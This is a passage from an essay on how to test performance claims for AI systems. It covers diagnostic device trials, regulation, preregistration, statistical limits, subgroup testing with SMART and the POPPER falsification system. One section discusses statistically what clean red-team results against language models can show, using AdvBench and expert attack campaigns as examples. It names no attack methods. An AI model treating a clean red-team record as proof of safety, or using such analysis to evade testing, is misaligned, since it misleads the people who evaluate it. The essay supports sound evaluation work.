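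The result changes if we count only what the American trial counted as disease, which was more than mild retinopathy. Only 4 of the Lausanne patients had it, and the device flagged all 4. It also flagged 98 of the 1,137 who did not, a specificity of 91%, almost the same as in the trial. The claim about specificity therefore survived, but the claim that a flagged patient probably has the disease failed. That was true of 73% of the flagged patients in the trial, where about a quarter of the participants had the disease, but of only 4% in Lausanne, where the screening programme took patients whose eyes had been healthy at an earlier examination. Four cases are too few to estimate sensitivity well. The study also left out 209 more patients whose photographs the device couldn't grade.

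Unreadable photographs were a bigger problem at a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the device on 875 inpatients without eye drops to widen their pupils. Only 63.4% of them got a result, compared with 96.1% of the patients whom the expert readers had graded in the American trial. But almost a quarter of the patients in the American trial had needed the drops, and staff could retake poor photographs, which the German protocol did not allow. Among the German patients who got a result, the device rated the disease more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%.

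The German patients included children as young as eight and people who had already been treated for retinopathy. The FDA had not authorized the device for either group. The study is therefore weak evidence against the claim the FDA accepted, but it would be much stronger evidence against a claim that the device "works for people with diabetes".

One comparison with a rival program does count against the specificity claim. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR flagged 332 of 758 patients as needing referral, including 141 of the 142 who did need it. This gives a specificity of about 69%, well below the 77.5% that the trial had ruled out. However, the reference standard was the consensus of human graders, some of whom agreed only moderately with each other.

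The choice of reference standard can change a result substantially. A review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, describes a Dutch study in which the same device had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the patients on one scale and 68% when they used another.

Abràmoff and colleagues found a similar gap in their trial of a successor system that uses a cheaper handheld camera. Its sensitivity was 79.6% per eye when measured against the detailed pictures, and the lower limit of the estimate was 75.1%, barely above the 75% that the trial had to rule out. Its sensitivity was 97.3% when measured against experts who read the same handheld photographs. The experts could not see disease outside the area that the camera covered, so missing that disease did not lower the software's score. A brochure could truthfully print either number, so a claim that doesn't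 name its reference standard is still incomplete.

### Claims and uses in law

Regulators also tie claims to uses. Under US law, a product counts as a medical device largely because of what its maker intends it for, and the FDA authorizes a device for a stated intended use. FDA regulations define intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, which the agency can infer from advertisements and sales talk as well as from the label. A company whose device is authorized for adults with no earlier diagnosis therefore can't simply advertise it for children. A major change in intended use generally requires a new submission with new evidence.

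The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act does not set the thresholds, so a provider could satisfy this part of it with a modest claim, as long as the claim is explicit.

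When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled these duties for August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Consumer law can apply to a vague claim too. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado told customers that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

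"98% accurate" doesn't specify a population, so Workado might have replied that it meant academic writing. That defence is weak in law, because the FTC judges an advertisement by what a reasonable customer would take it to mean, which in effect supplies the intended use that the seller left out. The settlement, final in August 2025, forbids Workado to make claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, so the burden of proof falls on the seller, as in the IDx-DR trial.

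### Registering the test in advance

Medical researchers have registered their trials publicly for decades, a practice called preregistration. It protects a test only if the trial is registered before it starts. Abràmoff and colleagues call their handheld-camera trial preregistered, but they enrolled the first patients on 3 March 2023 and registered the trial on 29 March. The delay probably did little harm, since an outside firm was keeping the results from the company, but readers have to take that on trust.

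Preregistration is rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals do not require it, and that experiments such as the 2020 and 2021 preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attracted few papers. They want publishers to make preregistration mandatory.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers have without preregistration. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment varied details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher who ran many versions and published one could have reported any of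 these results.

Researchers who use Vaccaro's preregistration template record the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome, the rule for interpreting it, and how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. They must also disclose their pilot tests. Otherwise they could try fifteen prompts, register the one that worked, and present the rerun as a fresh test.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter safeguard for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards, so the researcher can't tune the prompt to that model in advance.

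To test the idea, they built two tasks with known answers. In one, language models had to spot AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so any sizeable share of "AI" labels was a false finding. Across 20 models, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false finding with one model did not produce one with the next. They then followed their own protocol with the first eligible model released after the registration. Of the seven set-ups that had produced false findings with the previous model, six did not do so with the new one.

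Chance may explain part of this. In the other task the true value was 50%, and Thomas and colleagues counted any result of 53% or more, in a sample of 100, as a false finding. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so some of those findings would not have appeared again if the test had been repeated.

Their protocol doesn't directly suit a performance claim, which is about one model and not its successor. But the principle still applies, because a company can commit itself before there is any test data. IDx did this by having its software locked before any patients enrolled.

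Other proposals guard against changes made after the results are known. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, set out in advance how its abstract would describe most of the possible outcomes, so that a disappointing one couldn't be softened. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) registers its thresholds for a similar reason. The right threshold depends on the setting, so anyone who adjusts it after seeing the outcomes can make a safety check look effective.

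*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing claims that an AI research agent reached a result because of the experiments it ran. Other agents receive the same model, budget and starting information, but not the experimental results. If one of them matches the original score within a registered tolerance, the claim is refuted. In two tests on real data, none of 96 agents did, which suggests that the chance of success per attempt is below about 5%. Incomplete or uncertain tests are recorded as "inconclusive", so a claimant can't count an abandoned test as a pass. Ning and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and no independent body has yet certified a claim in this way.

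Published results rarely contain enough detail to show whether anyone planned the tests in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The field for a link to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark. This doesn't prove that nobody preregistered anything, because the sources may not have passed such links on.

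The main objection to making preregistration compulsory is that it would hamper exploration. Researchers have discovered some of the most important facts about AI models by accident, and they could not have registered a hypothesis about behaviour that nobody expected. Vaccaro accepts this concern but replies that preregistration doesn't forbid exploring. It only requires researchers to label what they found that way as exploratory, and a surprising finding becomes more credible if it then holds up in a registered test.

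This reply is convincing for performance claims. The mole company can try as many versions, cameras and patient groups as it likes while it decides what to promise. It is restricted only once it tells hospitals that a particular promise has been tested. However, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers reported that preregistration made their projects longer and more stressful, although on the whole they recommended it.

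Vaccaro also argues that publishing the code is not enough, despite the objection that anyone can easily rerun a computer experiment. Published code reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to report. It doesn't show how many other versions they tried first, and a reviewer with a deadline is unlikely to look for them.

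## When does passing a test support a claim?

Passing a test can be strong evidence for a claim or almost none, depending partly on what the testers assumed at the start. The mole company's promise is assumed true until someone refutes it. In the IDx-DR trial, the device was assumed to be inadequate, and its maker had to refute that. A classifier's score can easily be good enough to pass the first kind of test but not the second.

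### Who has to prove what

In a test on 100 moles at the 5% level, 16 or more errors refute the company's promise of at least 90% accuracy. If the company has to refute the opposite, the classifier can make no more than 4. Both limits come from the chance of exactly *k* errors when the true accuracy is 90% and the errors are independent, which is

C(100, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* moles out of 100. Adding up these chances gives 4.0% for 16 or more errors but 7.3% for 15 or more, and 2.4% for 4 or fewer but 5.8% for 5 or fewer.

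The same sums for 1,000 moles give narrower limits:

| | 100 moles | 1,000 moles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that refute "at least 90%" | 84 or fewer | 883 or fewer |
| Correct labels that settle nothing | 85 to 95 | 884 to 915 |
| Correct labels that support it | 96 or more | 916 or more |
| Chance that an 85% accurate classifier escapes refutation | 57% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a 95% accurate classifier earns support | 44% | over 99.9% |

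Passing a test on 1,000 moles is strong evidence against a shortfall of five percentage points. A test on 100 moles would miss a shortfall that large more than half the time. Passing the larger test is still weak evidence against a smaller shortfall, because a classifier that is 88% accurate would pass it 37% of the time.

Mayo's notion of severity gives a finer answer because it uses the actual score. Suppose the classifier gets exactly 90 of the 100 moles right. If its true accuracy were 80%, it would score below 90 in 99% of such tests, so the claim "above 80%" has a severity of 99% and is well supported. The severity is 90% for "above 85%" but only 42% for "above 90%", so a score equal to the promised figure is poor evidence for the promise. A score of 900 out of 1,000 supports "above 88%" with a severity of 97%, but it supports "above 90%" only slightly better than the smaller test did.

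The choice of null hypothesis also affects who wants to collect data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Its example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias. The city's rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name a null hypothesis. An employer gains by handing over as little data as possible if the auditor presumes that the tool complies, but has a reason to supply more if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. Presuming compliance also makes the rule hard to follow, because statistical significance is a standard for rejecting a null hypothesis, and no amount of data can confirm one to that standard.

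When the null hypothesis is that a model is bad, a model that doesn't pass the test may still be good. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tested whether models for law school admissions predict success in law school better than they predict an applicant's race or gender. The null hypothesis was that they do not. The data refuted it for gender but not for race. Coston calls the result for race inconclusive, because a sample too small to detect a difference would have produced the same result. The test limits how often a bad model passes, but we can't infer from that limit what share of the models that don't pass are bad.

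### No failures in *n* trials

Some promises concern failures so rare that the tester expects to see none. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

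*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more at the same confidence level takes 2,995 trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

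A popular formula for error bars makes a perfect score look certain, even on a small test. It puts the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, at √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), where *a* is the measured accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so at a perfect score its width is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that intervals do collapse this way in practice, on tests as small as 20 questions. By the exact calculation, a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a failure rate of 14%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other intervals that are just as easy to compute and remain reliable on small tests.

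### What a clean red-team result can establish

Developers of language models often report clean results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what such a result allows a developer to claim. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *Statistical sufficiency*: there are enough independent trials to detect the harm rate in question.
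2. *Distributional validity*: the test prompts represent what the model will meet in use.
3. *Structural generalization*: the model avoids the harm itself and has not merely learned to refuse particular wordings.

The rule of three applies only to the first condition. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responded harmfully to 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses on the test, but at a harm rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%. A result with no harmful responses is therefore good evidence against a 1% rate but almost no evidence against a 0.1% rate.

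Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's odds between two hypotheses, one with a given harm rate and one with half that rate. The odds change by a factor of

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

For AdvBench this is 0.07 when *p* is 1% but 0.77 when *p* is 0.1%, so in the second case even odds would barely move. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for various conclusions:

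| Conclusion from a clean result | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with rate *p* had less than a 5% chance of this result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Suites of this size can support useful claims about common harms, but developers need another kind of evidence for rare and catastrophic harms.

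The calculation of odds departs from both Popper and Mayo, since it assigns probabilities to hypotheses and needs a starting value for them. It also considers only two harm rates. That matters for the paper's finding that, above a certain harm rate, a test with no failures gives stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts and *p* at 1%, the result with no failures is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the shift in odds. But both results then favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single failure also suggests the lower rate. Kaur notes this reversal, which means the comparison does not show that an absence of failures outweighs evidence of danger.

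One reproducible failure is enough to refute a universal claim, such as a developer's claim that its model cannot produce working instructions for a certain weapon.

Expert red-teamers usually adapt each prompt to the model's last answer, so their prompts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. One campaign can still be strong evidence. If, for illustration, a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the odds fall by only a third. A high success rate against earlier models is therefore little guide to the value of a clean result. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, a developer can have the team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability, though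 few developers report having done so.

On the second condition, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is unsurprising because most users are not attackers. The right comparison might be with real attacks, but no large public collection of them exists. Whichever comparison is right, if a model's failures are concentrated in requests that the test almost never includes, a clean result puts no limit on how often the model fails in use.

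### When a thousand cases are worth fewer

All these calculations assume independent cases. Suppose the hospital photographs ten moles on each of 100 patients. If a patient's skin is unusually hard to photograph, the classifier may get all ten wrong, so the 1,000 photographs contain less information than photographs of 1,000 different patients. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

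1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With ten moles per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 1,000 photographs are worth about 526 independent ones.

Test suites for language models have the same structure, since they often contain many prompts written from one template or several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when calculated as if the questions were independent and 1.34 points when they were grouped by passage. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test the correction changed the standard error by just 10%, so testers have to measure the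 effect on each test. The correction needs many groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives unreliable intervals on small tests.

Asking the same question repeatedly is an extreme case of grouping. Language models choose their words partly at random, and repetition averages out that randomness but doesn't reduce the luck of which questions are on the test. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Counting the repeats as new questions makes the error bars too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this by treating all the answers to one question as a single group.

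The right count also depends on what the claim is about. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

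*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A claim about performance in intended use concerns a wider population, so it needs the wider error bars. Even those assume that the test questions are like a random sample of that population, although nobody drew them at random.

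### Using a test more than once

Imagine that the classifier gets 12 of the hospital's 100 moles wrong. The company studies the 12 mistakes, adds similar photographs to its training set, and runs the new version on the same 100 moles, where it makes 3 errors. This result is weaker support for the promise of 90% accuracy than the table above indicates, because the company has fitted the new version to those moles. It might well have got 97 right even if its accuracy on other moles had not improved.

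*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees. Using fresh data for every audit solves that problem, though repeated testing still gives a poor model more chances to pass by luck. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but each score a developer receives still reveals a little about the hidden test.

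Testers can also spoil a test by looking at the results as they arrive and stopping when they like them. A hospital that reruns an ordinary test after every mole will eventually reject the 90% claim, even if the classifier is exactly 90% accurate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a method that allows such peeking. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim on each case. One fair bet against "at least 90%" doubles the stake when the classifier is wrong and multiplies it by 8/9 when it is right. At 90% accuracy the stake stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and a theorem guarantees that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20. Against a classifier that is 80% accurate, this takes about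 75 moles on average.

Zhou and colleagues apply this method to audits in which the auditor searches for a subgroup where the model does badly. They test two null hypotheses at once. The first is that the model meets the required standard in every subgroup above a certain size. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually settle on subgroups where it does not. Rejecting the second hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular audit. It shows that the model meets the standard in every such subgroup only if the auditor's method would, given enough time, have found a bad subgroup if there was one. Passing a weak auditor's search therefore gives the model little support, as does passing a 20-patient test.

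### From past tests to future patients

A hospital buys the classifier to make predictions about future patients. Salmon (1981) argued in *Rational Prediction* that Popper's philosophy gives no reason to rely on a well-tested theory for such predictions.

Test results describe past events and by themselves imply nothing about future ones. To make a prediction, the hospital has to add a general premise, such as "this classifier is right 90% of the time". Test results can refute some of these premises but leave infinitely many. For example, "this classifier is right 90% of the time until New Year and 50% of the time afterwards" fits the results so far equally well but implies a very different accuracy in January. The hospital therefore needs a reason to prefer one unrefuted premise to another.

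Popper would choose the better corroborated premise. But he also insisted that a theory's degree of corroboration is only a report on its past performance, which "could not be used to predict future performance". Salmon asked how corroboration could then justify a choice that depends entirely on future performance. It might still be a good guide to which theory a scientist should investigate next, but someone who has to act on a prediction needs it to be true.

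Popper replied that we should not *rely* on any theory, because none can be shown to be true, but that we do have to choose, and it is rational to choose the best-tested theory because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. His follower John Watkins added that someone choosing between two otherwise equal hypotheses can only go on their corroboration, meaning how well they have stood up to tests. Salmon answered that people could also toss a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that there is no other *rational* basis for the choice, he was assuming that corroboration is a rational basis, which was the point in dispute. Showing that no method is more rational than science is not enough either, because if every method of prediction lacked a justification, no method would be more rational than consulting fortune cookies.

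Some of Popper's defenders reject the demand for a justification. In *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester argues that no procedure can make a theory more likely to be true, so it is a mistake to ask for one. A reader objected that, on this view, someone leaving a tall building might as well toss a coin to choose between the lift and the window. Forrester replied that an unrefuted theory implies that the jump will hurt, which contradicts the idea that it is safe. But a theory on which falls become harmless tomorrow is also unrefuted, and his reply doesn't explain why we should act on the first theory and not the second. In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Frederick (2020) concedes that Popper's advice about action is inconsistent with Popper's rejection of induction, but he thinks falsificationism can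 deal with the practical problem in another way.

Mayo keeps Popper's demand for severe tests but allows a positive conclusion when a claim passes one. Suppose the classifier gets 96 of 100 moles right. If its accuracy were 90% or less, it would have scored lower about 98% of the time or more. On Mayo's account, the result is therefore evidence that its accuracy is above 90%. The hospital can apply this conclusion to the whole population of moles it sampled this year, but not to next year's population, because the 98% was calculated by treating the moles as random draws from a single population.

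The sampling theorem that Balduzzi used explicitly assumes that the distribution of cases and the rule for labelling them stay fixed. If they do, and the classifier doesn't change either, the test result also limits next year's error rate. This follows by deduction, without a principle of induction. But the theorem rules out the hypothesis that accuracy will drop to 50% at New Year only by assumption, because such a drop would require the distribution, the labelling rule or the classifier to change.

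The hospital doesn't need that assumption for a closed collection. If it has 50,000 stored photographs and picks 1,000 of them at random for testing, the random draw justifies the conclusion about the other 49,000, however varied they are. A conclusion about next year's patients still needs the assumption, because the hospital can't include them in a random sample.

Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence in well-tested theories ultimately rested on his belief that nature is regular. The hospital needs a much narrower belief, that its future patients, cameras and diagnoses will resemble those in the test. It could test this belief by having a laboratory examine 100 randomly chosen moles each month and applying the rule of 16 errors, though this would reveal a fall in accuracy only after doctors had used the classifier on that month's patients.

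## How are likely failures found among countless possible ones?

A test on 1,000 randomly chosen moles estimates the classifier's average accuracy, but a high average can hide serious failures. The classifier might do badly on freckled skin, on men over 80, or on photographs taken under one clinic's yellow lamp. There are endless possible groups like these, and a hospital that checks every one it can define will find many that appear to fail only by chance.

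### The cost of looking everywhere

A slice is a subgroup of the data that meets some condition, such as "aged 72 or over". Suppose the hospital has recorded 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient. Each fact defines two slices, such as smokers and non-smokers, and each of the 190 pairs of facts defines four more, such as male smokers, for a total of 800. For simplicity, suppose the hospital has 100 moles from each slice and the classifier is exactly 90% accurate on every slice.

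Checking a slice is a hypothesis test. If the hospital counts 16 or more errors as a failure, each slice has a 4% chance of failing by chance alone, so about 32 of the 800 will look like failures. This expected number is the same whether or not the slices overlap.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 800 tests, a 5% risk becomes about 0.006% per test, and the hospital needs 24 errors before it reports a slice. That removes nearly all the false alarms but also hides real failures. The last column below gives the chance of catching a slice where the true accuracy is only 80%:

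| Slices tested | Errors in 100 that count as a failure | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching the bad slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800, no correction | 16 or more | 32 | 87% |
| 800, corrected | 24 or more | 0.03 | 19% |
| 10, corrected | 19 or more | 0.05 | 64% |

A milder correction allows some false alarms but limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the *m* results by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, and reports the first *k* results. The procedure hardly helps when there is only one real failure, because with 800 slices and *α* at 5%, a lone finding still needs a p-value of about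 0.00006. It helps most when there are many real failures, because the weakest of 40 findings needs a p-value of only 0.0025.

The hospital could also test fewer slices and choose them well. With ten, it would catch the bad slice 64% of the time, provided that slice is among them.

### Asking a language model where to look

Rauba and colleagues built SMART to choose those few slices. They call the approach context-aware testing, because knowledge of the task guides the choice.

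SMART first gives a language model, usually GPT-4, a short description of the task, the names and typical values of the data columns, and a summary of the training cases the tested model got wrong. The language model proposes groups on which the tested model may do worse, with a reason for each. For a model that predicts which Open University students will fail or withdraw, the language model proposed students with disabilities, students from poorer areas and students who had attempted the course before.

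SMART then turns each proposal into a condition on the data, so "elderly patients" becomes "age ≥ 72". Either the language model picks the cut-off, or an algorithm looks for the one that produces the largest difference in accuracy between the two sides. In a step that Rauba and colleagues call self-falsification, SMART compares the tested model's accuracy in the slice with its overall accuracy, calculates a p-value, and drops the proposal if the difference is not significant. Finally, it writes a report.

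On one healthcare dataset, SMART predicted trouble with patients aged 72 or over and with patients who had several other illnesses. Accuracy for the older patients differed from the average by 19.4 percentage points, with a p-value that rounds to zero, so SMART marked that hypothesis "supported". For patients with several other illnesses, the gap was only 2.7 points and the p-value was 0.90, so it marked that hypothesis "not supported".

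Rauba and colleagues compared SMART with five tools that search the data without any knowledge of the task. One experiment used British records of prostate cancer patients and models that predict whether a patient will die. Each tool picked its worst slice on the training data, and the researchers then measured the accuracy gap between that slice and everyone else on separate test data:

| Tool | Gap for logistic regression | Gap for XGBoost |
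|---|---|---|
| SMART | 37 points | 26 points |
| SMART without self-falsification | 17 points | 9 points |
| Sliceline, the best of the other tools | 26 points | 18 points |

Another experiment created failures in known groups so that the researchers could count how many each method missed. They simulated data on reoffending with five characteristics (gender, race, age, income and education), then replaced some of the model's predictions for chosen groups with random ones. With one corrupted group, SMART missed it in none of 20 runs and the best rival missed it in one. With two corrupted groups, SMART missed 5% of them and the best rival missed 40%. With three, SMART missed 38% and the best rival missed 68%.

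This simulation suited SMART, because gender, race, age, income and education are the first things anyone would think to check. A harder test would have hidden the failure somewhere unexpected. In another test, the task was to predict loan defaults from random columns, such as a person's favourite colour and the local rainfall. SMART correctly reported no failures, while three of the other tools reported 20 each, the most they were allowed. But SMART first prompts the language model to judge whether the columns could plausibly matter, and it can stop there without searching the data for failures. Stopping there avoids false alarms, but it would also miss a real failure that nobody could have guessed. When the researchers replaced the column names with meaningless labels, SMART found smaller gaps.

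### What SMART puts at risk

The term "self-falsification" overstates what SMART does to its predictions of failure. SMART tests each prediction against the null hypothesis that accuracy in the slice equals overall accuracy. If the data refute the null hypothesis, SMART counts the predicted failure as supported. If they don't, SMART drops the prediction for lack of evidence, which is weaker than refuting it. SMART would probably drop a prediction about a slice of a dozen patients even if the model did badly on them. To refute "accuracy is at least five points lower for these patients", the tester would need enough data to rule out a gap of five points or more.

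An empty list of failures doesn't show that the model works, either. SMART compares each slice with the model's own average, so a model that is 60% accurate on every slice passes every comparison. The test also doesn't account for the direction of the gap, so a slice where the model does unusually well can count as a finding.

A sample report in the paper's appendix shows how easily these distinctions get lost. It covers American prostate cancer patients, and its table marks two predicted failures as unsupported. One concerned patients with more than two other illnesses, whose accuracy gap was zero to two decimal places. The other concerned 94 patients with the most aggressive tumour grade in the data, for whom the model was slightly more accurate than average. Yet the language model's advice below the table warns of "decreased performance" for both groups.

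### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data

The p-values have a further problem when the algorithm chooses the cut-off. Suppose it tries many ages, finds the largest gap at 72, and calculates the p-value from the same patients. The calculation treats 72 as fixed in advance, so the p-value comes out too small. Ten unrelated conditions, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Ten neighbouring ages share most of their patients, so the risk is lower, but it still exceeds 5%. The Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this if "elderly patients" counts as one test however many ages the algorithm tried.

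Rauba and colleagues describe SMART as forming and testing its slices on the training data, although they mention a validation set elsewhere. Testing on the training data can also miss failures if the model learned from the same cases, because a large neural network may get all of them right, and then no slice would show a gap.

Neither objection applies to the gaps in the table, because the researchers measured them on data they had not used to choose the slices. In a related experiment on the British records, an average of 9.45 of SMART's 10 slices still differed significantly from the average on test data, or 8.85 after a Bonferroni correction. A hospital can get the same protection by using SMART to choose cut-offs on half the patients and testing them on the other half.

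The table is less informative about self-falsification itself, because the version without that step also set its cut-offs differently. It used the language model's guesses, while the full version searched the training data for the largest gap. The improvement from 17 points to 37 may therefore be due as much to better cut-offs as to discarding bad hypotheses. When the researchers took slices developed with British data and tested them on American patients, the two versions tied, each with 8.35 out of 10 slices significant after correction.

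Once SMART has found a likely failure, the hospital can use it to test the company's claim. "At least 90% accurate for patients aged 72 or over" is a single hypothesis, so data from new patients can refute it without correcting for the slices the hospital examined earlier.

### Betting on the consequences of a hypothesis

SMART can test a suspicion about elderly patients because the data has a column for age. A doctor may also suspect that poor light causes the classifier to make errors, but nobody recorded the lighting. The hospital can still test this indirectly, by checking whether errors are more common at clinics with old lamps or whether the classifier's answers change when someone darkens a stored photograph.

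Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automate this kind of indirect test in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. Their system, POPPER, uses language-model agents, which are programs that plan and carry out steps by themselves. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis from only a description of the available data. Another language model checks that the consequence is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value. The cycle repeats until the evidence is strong enough or the system reaches its limit on tests. They tried POPPER on hypotheses from fields such as biology and economics, not on claims about trained models.

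POPPER has to combine p-values from tests that it chose one after another, and that it could stop at any moment. It does this with e-values, which work like the auditor's imaginary stake described earlier. An e-value is the payout from a stake of 1 on a bet against the null hypothesis, where the bet may not make money on average if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value with a formula that, for the setting used in its published example, is

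*e* = 0.5 / √*p*.

If the null hypothesis is true and *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average payout is exactly 1. A p-value of 1 halves the stake, and a p-value of 0.0001 multiplies it by 50. POPPER carries the whole stake into each new test, so the payouts multiply. A tester who accepts a 10% risk of error can stop and reject the null hypothesis when the stake reaches 10, as the auditor with a 5% risk could stop at 20.

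In the published example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The first test, for physical interactions between the relevant proteins, gave a p-value of 1, which cut the stake to 0.5. The second found that the activity of ZAP70 is correlated with that of related genes across tissues, and its p-value of 0.0088 raised the stake to 2.67. The third produced no p-value and, judging from the final total, halved the stake. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits with a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the stake to 30.78.

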